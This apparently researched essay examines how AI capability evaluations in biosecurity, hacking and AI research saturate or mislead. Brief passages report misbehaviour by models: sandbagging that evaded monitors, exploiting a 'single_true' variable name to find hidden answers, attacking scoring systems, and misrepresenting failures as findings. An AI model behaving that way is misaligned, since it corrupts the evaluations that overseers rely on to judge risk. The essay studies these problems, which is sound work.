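The VCT percentages look low partly because the marking is strict. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it selects every true one and no false one. Suppose a question has six statements and a model judges each correctly 91 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole question right about 57 per cent of the time (0.91⁶), close to GPT-6 Astra's score. Someone who judges 78 per cent of statements correctly will score about 23 per cent, close to the experts' average.

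The format can also hide progress. OpenAI first reported results on an easier version of VCT, with one right answer per question, and its o1 and o3 models both scored 59 per cent. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that when SecureBio later tested both models on the stricter version, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44. The two versions had slightly different questions, but the easier one had probably reached its ceiling.

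### Where the order of saturation breaks

The tests have saturated roughly in order of the skill they test, from recall towards creation. In June 2025, Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated but not VCT, and no model is near full marks on BenchBench-Protocol. The tests in the middle follow this order much less closely.

OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, removed the options and asked for short written answers. GPT-6 Astra scores 41 per cent on this version, below the 54 per cent scored by the 80th-percentile expert in a group of 19 scientists with doctorates. Both versions use the same procedures and planted errors, so the difference between them comes from having to produce the correction instead of recognising it.

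Astra beats the experts on TroubleshootingBench, even though that test should be harder than open-ended ProtocolQA because its procedures rely on tacit knowledge and cannot have leaked from the internet. Astra's scores on the two tests differ by only 7 points, while the experts' differ by 18. Whether a model outscores the experts therefore depends as much on how difficult the questions are for the experts as on how difficult they are for the model.

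OpenAI believes TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it, although Astra got fewer than half the answers right. In the terms used for the 60 benchmarks, this would be stagnation. A failed experiment often has several plausible causes, so a sensible answer that differs from the expert's may be marked wrong. That could keep scores low no matter how good the models are. OpenAI was still using the test eight weeks later, in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

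BenchBench-Protocol has a similar weakness, because its rubrics are based on one scientist's change to the procedure. At least two other scientists reviewed each task, but another might have adapted the procedure differently and just as well. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did worse when a task depended on an expert's judgement of the most likely or best approach. The model grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, was also one of the nine models tested, although a second grader gave similar scores. There is no human baseline, so nobody can say whether 59 per cent is worrying.

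### When a model refuses to answer

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes scores harder to interpret at every level, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on OpenAI's private test of tacit knowledge, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. Experts scored 80 per cent when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to calculate an upper limit, Astra's score rose to 90 per cent.

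The two scores differ by 16 questions. If Astra would have done as well on those 16 as on the other 44, its true score would be about 86 per cent, still above the experts. But questions that provoke refusals may not be typical.

SecureBio instead leaves out the refused questions, which works badly when a model refuses most of a test. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 per cent of the questions in SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered, which may have been unusually easy. A better solution is to test a version of the model that has not learned to refuse, as OpenAI and SecureBio do for some tasks.

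### Tasks closer to research

OpenAI uses other tests to judge whether a model could help an expert develop a new threat. In four of them, the model predicts laboratory results, such as how changes to a human protein affect its activity. A computer compares the predictions with the measurements, so disagreement between graders does not affect the scores.

Deciding which score should cause concern is difficult. In the protein test, OpenAI set the threshold at an R² of 0.60, meaning the predictions account for 60 per cent of the variation in the measurements. Astra reached 0.40 and also fell short on the other three tests. But OpenAI describes the thresholds for its three newest tests as difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

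Automatic scoring can also go wrong. In an older test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but the test was meant to hide this. Some trial versions of the model inferred it from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". The released Astra scored 0 per cent, although choosing one candidate at random would have scored about 20. Presumably it kept choosing several candidates or none, in which case the score is a poor measure of its knowledge of proteins.

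The November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 includes two tests that come closer to original research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes EUREKA-Bench, in which a model develops a new method for a prediction task in computational biology. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on held-out results and grades its novelty separately, so a computer can check one part of this Create task, but the other needs judgement. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an unpublished experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses only 21 experimental results, so two equally good models could get different scores by chance.

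Most of SecureBio's agent tests are scored automatically, as many hacking tests are. In one, the agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the tools the model rebuilt recovered 82 per cent of the originals' performance on average.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and look for dangerous abilities that fixed tests might miss, but the method produces no such score. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours doing this with GPT-5.5. In one conversation, the model planned a series of experiments that largely matched a real, then unpublished study. No quiz would have revealed this, but one match doesn't show how often the model would succeed. Other experts might also have judged the plan differently, just as doctors often disagree about the same medical advice.

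### Novices with and without models

Unlike these tests, an uplift study measures what people can do with a model's help. It compares people who can use AI models with people who have only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 57 biology novices and eight tests that need no laboratory.

Ten participants with mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the shorter questions over two months, switching between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each, either with models or without. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had 90 minutes for most of the multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

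Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, which is about 3.5 times as high. The study's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. The table gives the main results by test.

| Test | Novices with models, per cent | Comparison groups, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 28 | Novices without models 5; experts 22 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41 | Novices without models 10; experts 31; models alone 41 on average |
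| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25 | Experts 33; models alone 49 |
| LAB-Bench | 42 | Models alone 61 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | Models alone 11 on average and 21 at best |
| ABC-Bench, a DNA design task | 78 | Novices without models 17 |
| Long-form virology | 53 | Novices without models 58 |

Novices using models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so part of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time.

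Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The novices apparently did not always recognise a good answer, although 83 per cent of those with models tried to check the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Humanity's Last Exam was an exception because people contribute more on less structured tasks. The evidence for this is thin, because the novices' score of 28 per cent corresponds to 5 right answers out of 18 and the best model's score to about 4. A few participants had also discovered that the questions were online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

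Most of the tests had answer keys, but the researchers used a rubric to mark long-form virology, a six-part design exercise. The instructions for the last part left out a requirement that accounted for 3 of its 10 criteria, so the researchers marked people on the other 7 but models on all 10. Two models refused most of the exercise and scored zero on the parts they refused.

The exercise also became easier than its builders had intended, because participants received the key scientific paper at the start. They had to interpret a known method instead of finding one. Zhang and colleagues think this change in the skill tested explains why access to models made no significant difference.

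### From the screen to the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such gains carry over to laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The models came from the same three companies and mostly the same generation as those in the written study. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and complete two supporting tasks.

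The marking was about as objective as it could be. Instruments counted cells and measured DNA, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. But people still had to decide what counted as success. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial, before they learned which participants had used models.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
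|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 per cent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 69 per cent | 55 per cent |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (P = 0.059). The group with models also generally got further. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in that group succeeded. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a modest hindrance or a large benefit.

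The trial was too small for such rare successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rate they saw, detecting even a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, by a standard calculation (80 per cent power, two-sided test). The trial makes an effect as large as the one in the written tests look unlikely, but it doesn't show that models were useless.

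One reason for the gap is that a written question usually covers a single step, while laboratory work requires many steps to succeed in a row. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) makes the point that errors compound. If an experiment has ten steps and someone has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, the whole experiment works only about 35 per cent of the time.

Written questions also come from experts, who know the right terms and which details matter. A novice may leave out a crucial detail and not notice when the reply is wrong. Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

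### Ruling risk out and ruling it in

A low score on a written test is more informative than a high one. Making a biological weapon requires knowledge, and a model cannot supply knowledge it lacks, so a low score helps rule out the risk. But the work also takes equipment, materials and practical skill, so a high score is not enough to establish that the risk exists. Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that good results on the existing tests were highly ambiguous, but agreed that such results justified precautions.

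A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could and the test measures something that matters. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. The open-ended version of ProtocolQA is the only one of OpenAI's four tests of how much a model could help novices on which Astra still scores below the experts. But Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct published procedure, which makes the test less relevant. OpenAI treats Astra as a high biological risk despite its below-expert score on this test.

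Written tests can stop being useful for ruling out risk well before models saturate them. On VCT, o3 scored only 44 per cent, which left room for the test to rank better models. But o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists, so its score was not evidence that it lacked expert knowledge.

Developers then need other evidence, and trials with people are slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from one of the laboratory trial's senior authors. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. SecureBio had less than three weeks between gaining access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and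 no distinct step up in biological ability.

A laboratory trial does not always cost more than a written test. METR puts the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a written test on each new model almost for free, but that advantage shrinks if models overtake the experts within months. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check what the written scores mean. That schedule makes sense only if a developer can still strengthen the safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model.

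Even a well-run trial may underestimate the risk, because determined attackers would have more time and could learn to use the models better, or overestimate it, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some tasks. A trial of whether models help experts design something new would be even harder to run. METR notes that success is more difficult to define for novel research than for an established procedure. The higher level of thinking does seem to make this kind of evaluation harder, although the lack of an agreed right answer could also explain the difficulty.

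### Do written tests still predict success?

Defenders of written tests can reply that the novices failed partly because the models gave them bad advice, which a written test can detect. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' conversations from the trial and found that the models had often been wrong, for example recommending unsuitable DNA fragments, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

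The trial's results fit this explanation. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where participants got usable step-by-step instructions. For assembling DNA, the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials, and the group with models did no better at ordering the right materials. This suggests knowing how accurate the advice was would have helped predict where models would be useful.

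Existing written tests had not shown that the models would advise novices poorly. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on a written test of assembling DNA, but the models still gave poor advice about it. Participants who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, though people may also ask for more help when they are struggling.

A test made from novices' own questions might predict better than one made from experts' questions. Evaluators could ask each new model the questions from the trial and check its advice against what would have worked. This would be much faster than a new trial, but it would not show whether better advice leads to more successful experiments.

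### What developers disclose about marking

Outsiders can judge these results only if developers explain how they obtained them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, if people grade the answers, a report should describe the graders, the grading process and how often the graders agreed. If a model grades them, the report should name the model and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models.

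Reed and colleagues applied the standard to 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They assessed 23 criteria covering individual tests and the reports as a whole. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were partly met by at least one, and the remaining 7 were met by none. No report included an example question, full details of how the developer prompted the model, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusions.

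OpenAI's report disclosed less about a set of long-form questions on biological risk than about open-ended ProtocolQA, although readers need more disclosure when answers are long. It at least partly met 8 of the 22 applicable criteria for the long-form questions and 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA. Reed and colleagues caution that applying the criteria takes judgement and that three reports are a small sample. They also have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

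The GPT-6 Astra card supports that impression in some ways. For each of its four tests of how much the model helps novices, OpenAI gives the number of questions, the experts' scores and the effect of refusals. But for the two tests with written answers, OpenAI does not say who or what graded them, or how often two graders would have agreed. On open-ended ProtocolQA, Astra scores 13 points below the expert threshold, or 9 if refusals count as correct, and a reader cannot tell whether a different grader would have closed that gap.

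## Hacking and AI research: open-ended tasks with and without an automatic score

A written biology test can only describe laboratory work, but a test of computer work can have the model do the real task. Developers treat two kinds of computer work, hacking and AI research, as dangerous. A model that hacks well could help criminals break into systems, and one that does AI research well could help build stronger models faster than anyone can make them safe. Both skills involve analysing something unfamiliar and then making something new, so they sit at about the same Bloom levels. But a hacking test can usually be scored automatically, which is not true of much of AI research.

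### Hacking tests used up in two years

In the most common kind of hacking test, the test's builders hide a string of characters, called a flag, inside a system with a weakness. A model that submits the right string has broken in, so nobody needs to judge how inventive the attack was.

Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, appeared in August 2024. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5 per cent of them without hints. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a score of about 100 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model with a 15 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a task more than 99 per cent of the time under that rule.

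Some professionals had given up on the public tests before then. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 Slater's team considered the tests "totally saturated". Armadin has a commercial reason to advertise this, but other evidence supports its claim. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a limited suite of hacking tasks run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, even with a cap on how much text they could process. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on another hacking test, ExploitBench.

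Several groups track this progress with METR's time horizon, which grades tasks by how long they take people. Evaluators give a model many tasks, record which ones it completes and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the human time at which that curve crosses one half. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert three hours, though it may finish them much faster.

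The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that involved ten professional security experts. The study found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a hacking horizon of about three hours, and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months for the period before Mythos Preview, depending on which data it left out.

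At these rates, making tasks harder helps only briefly. If a test builder wrote tasks that take experts four times as long as the hardest ones the best model can manage, models would catch up after two doublings, or 8 to 11 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than the earlier trend predicted, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI has also built harder tests, in which a model has to carry an attack through a simulated company network. These tests require sustained planning, but the networks are small and undefended, and the model already has access when it starts. Real intruders also have to avoid being noticed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found AI agents much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at finding software flaws. So models are better at the part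 of hacking that can be checked with a flag, and fewer tests cover the rest.

An automatic score can also reward cheating. In some of METR's longest tasks, agents that appeared to succeed had cheated, for instance by attacking the scoring system. Such cheating makes the score worthless in a test of research, though it is hard to call it a failure of skill in a hacking test.

### Why long time horizons are uncertain

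Some AI research tasks have an automatic score, just as hacking tasks do. If a model has to make a program run faster, timing the program shows whether it succeeded. A program can also check the results of most of METR's original time-horizon tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and hacking.

Models have nearly exhausted them as well. METR's Ajeya Cotra described the problem in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, it estimated about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newer model's horizon could therefore be barely longer than its predecessor's or more than ten times as long.

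The interval widens when a model fails too few tasks. To find where a model's success rate drops to one half, evaluators need tasks it usually completes and tasks it usually fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, that point is at or beyond the longest task lengths tested, and small chance effects in a few long tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR labels measurements above 16 hours on its older set of tasks as unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR's results for Claude Mythos fell in a range where they were not robust enough for precise comparison.

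Human times are also least certain for long tasks. METR has skilled people attempt each task without prior knowledge of it and averages the times of those who succeed, or estimates the time if nobody does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to see how much this uncertainty matters. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

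The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, so newer models' horizons would be too low and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

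The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises growth over a year from a factor of about 10 to about 17. METR thinks the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for models rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The reanalysis found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although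 both are tenfold increases.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update that addresses some of these problems. The rest of its title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks relevant to AI research.

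Progress continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. Going from Opus 4.5's five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate, and Astra came out about ten months after Opus 4.5.

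By contrast, models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In Bloom's terms, designing an evaluation belongs at Create and scoring an argument at Evaluate, which are the top two levels.

Models have nonetheless improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier their designs were "clearly below the bar", while those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above" it. A design can clear the bar and still not be useful, perhaps because the bar is well below what METR's researchers would want for their own work. The result therefore depends heavily on the standard the graders apply. Graders don't have to choose a standard for a hacking task, because the model either finds the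 flag or doesn't.

These verdicts are also hard to turn into a trend. A time horizon is measured in hours, so researchers can calculate its doubling time. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" only rank designs, and nobody knows how much better a model has to be to move from one to the other. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

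In the philosophy task, a model can be worse than people at scoring arguments only if there is a better set of scores to compare both with, and those scores also have to come from people. If the philosophers who supplied them disagree as much as the essay readers of 1961 did, a model could do badly merely because of a difference in taste. This objection is weaker for the evaluation designs, because METR's researchers are the people who would use them.

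If Jason Wei is right that models learn checkable tasks more easily, training could explain any weakness in their judgement. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that other skills might not have sped up as much. The lack of a way to check judgement doesn't show that models are bad at it, or that they must learn it last.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

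Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them work its own employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. A rubric lists what an employee's version would have to get right. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in the November results, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the key findings.

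GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent when people graded the work, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

Hand grading does not always find a difference that benchmarks miss. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent. Their scores on the index were also close, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

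No model met the standard on any task, but a model can satisfy most of a rubric and still fall short, because the standard requires every item. If a task has 20 items and a model has an 82 per cent chance of satisfying each one, independently of the others, it will satisfy all 20 only about 2 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per item, it will do so only about 36 per cent of the time. Fable 5.2 and Astra tie at zero on the number of tasks they could take over completely. Pass-or-fail scoring can therefore hide differences between models near the bottom of a test as well as near the top.

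Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. A test that drops each task models master will keep showing that models have mastered none of the tasks left in it. Dropping those tasks makes sense if the aim is to find out what still needs a person, but the headline result then cannot show how much of the organisation's work models can do.

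Some items on a rubric matter far more than others. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The rest of the experiment might earn most of the marks, but the finding would mislead a colleague who relied on it. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI say that every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

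The reliability of the 17-point gap depends on who graded the work, how many graders there were and whether they agreed. The October account of the test doesn't include the number of graders or a measure of their agreement. If one employee graded everything, that person's preference for the way Claude models present their work could explain part of the gap, and adding more tasks would not remove this bias. Epoch AI's staff know what the organisation needs, so they are good judges of whether it could use the work. But they also share its habits, and graders from another research group might prefer a busier chart or a bolder plan.

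The number of tasks also matters. Suppose the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 10 tasks, the standard error of the average gap is about 6 points (20/√10), so an average gap of 17 points would be hard to attribute to chance. With five tasks, the standard error is about 9 points, and the evidence for a real difference is borderline.

### Passing the tests is not the same as being merged

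Software allows a closer comparison between an automatic score and a person's judgement, because both can apply to the same piece of work. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch (add it to the official code). They consider whether it works and whether others will be able to read and maintain it.

METR has twice compared automatic scoring with holistic evaluation. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38 per cent of the agent's attempts passed the projects' tests, but none was ready to merge, mostly because of missing tests or documentation, or poor code quality.

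In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers were not perfectly consistent. When METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68 per cent. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the agents, because they could not respond to a reviewer's comments as a human programmer normally would.

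Better tests close part of the gap. Dong and colleagues used results from a stricter set of tests for SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 17.7 per cent of the median agent's patches that had passed the ordinary tests. The table applies these findings to an imaginary agent that passes the ordinary tests on 78 per cent of the tasks, about the middle of the range for the ten best agents.

| Who or what judges the patches | Tasks solved, per cent |
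|---|---|
| The project's own tests | 78 |
| Stricter tests | About 64 |
| Maintainers, adjusted for their own inconsistency | About 39 to 54 |

The last row gives a range because METR's results can be applied in two ways. The figure is 39 per cent if maintainers reject half of the passing patches, and 54 per cent if the gap stays at 24 points. Newer agents may write better code than the ones METR studied, so even the upper figure could be too low.

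Patches that look finished under the ordinary tests can thus be far from finished under stricter ones. On the ordinary tests, the ten best agents scored within 3.6 points of one another, compared with a range of 19.2 points for the ten best in September 2024, and Dong and colleagues could not tell them apart statistically. The stricter tests made it possible to tell more agents apart. Of the 30 best agents, 23 were indistinguishable from the leader under the ordinary tests, but only five remained in the leading group under the stricter ones.

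The stricter tests still could not reliably rank neighbouring agents. They reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Maintainers' judgements might separate the agents better because they leave more room for improvement, but they would also add noise, since maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches their own projects had merged.

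### What evaluators do when automatic scores run out

Evaluators can still get a measurement in several ways, but all of them grade what a model did, and grading cannot reveal whether the model underperformed on purpose.

The cheapest option is to give graded credit instead of a pass or fail. Dong and colleagues spent only about $115 on the 156 runs of their programming tasks. But the task needs something to measure, and credit above the pass mark helps only if models often beat the reference solution. On METR's tasks, only 3.7 per cent of runs did. How the measurements are combined also matters. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of program speed, counts failed tasks so heavily that its official score could not separate seven models, although a simple pass-or-fail count on most of the same tasks put them into four distinct groups.

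Open-ended work can also get graded scores from a rubric like Epoch AI's, but people have to write the rubric and mark the work, and a high total may come from the easy items. *We tried to automate Epoch* gives the example of research planning, where models can suggest promising directions but struggle to turn them into experiments someone could run.

Graders can also compare a model's work with a person's without being told which is which, as in OpenAI's GDPval. Unlike a rubric total, the resulting score shows whether the model did as well as a professional. METR's 47 human patches served a similar purpose, because without them a reader might have taken every rejection as a fault in the model's work.

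Longer tasks take more expert time to evaluate. If a task takes a working week, each human version takes an expert about 40 hours. Three versions, enough to give some idea of how much people differ, take about 120 hours, not counting the time needed to compare them. Graders may also recognise a model's style, and then the comparison is no longer blind. Using a model to make the comparison would save time, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

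Using several graders per answer reduces the effect of any one person's taste. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if two graders' marks correlate at 0.4, it takes six graders to reach a reliability of 0.8. An examiner can hire more readers for essays, but few people can judge whether a new evaluation of AI systems is any good. Many of them may work together and share the same ideas about good research, and averaging their marks would not correct for those shared ideas.

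Evaluators can also observe people using AI in their jobs instead of giving the AI a test. The tasks are then real, and the people who set them have a reason to care about the results. METR has run studies that compare how long developers take with and without AI. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explains why these studies have become harder to interpret. Some developers kept work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up, which would make AI look less helpful than it is. Many also run several AI agents at once, which distorts measures based on the time each task takes. Suppose a developer would need two hours for each of three tasks without AI. With three agents working at once, each task takes three hours, but the developer finishes all three in three hours instead of six.

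AI developers see real use most clearly because their own researchers rely on the models every day, and their internal data can differ greatly from benchmark results. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees had given them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such data with benchmarks by the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The length expected from benchmarks was 33 times what OpenAI found internally and 41 times what Google found.

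Naam concludes that the charts greatly exaggerate what models can do. But the long horizons are estimates converted from scores on Epoch AI's index, not METR's own measurements, which are unreliable at that length. Employees may also give models their vaguest or most awkward problems, or judge success more strictly than a test program does. The gap is probably too large for these differences to explain entirely, and it is consistent with the results from Epoch AI and the maintainers. It is still unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the models and how much to the way each company chose and graded the tasks.

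Outsiders can rarely check internal data, but Anthropic gave METR access to unpublished information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI helping with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Even with this access, METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score.

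Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on the removed material. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that material, which had several plausible explanations.
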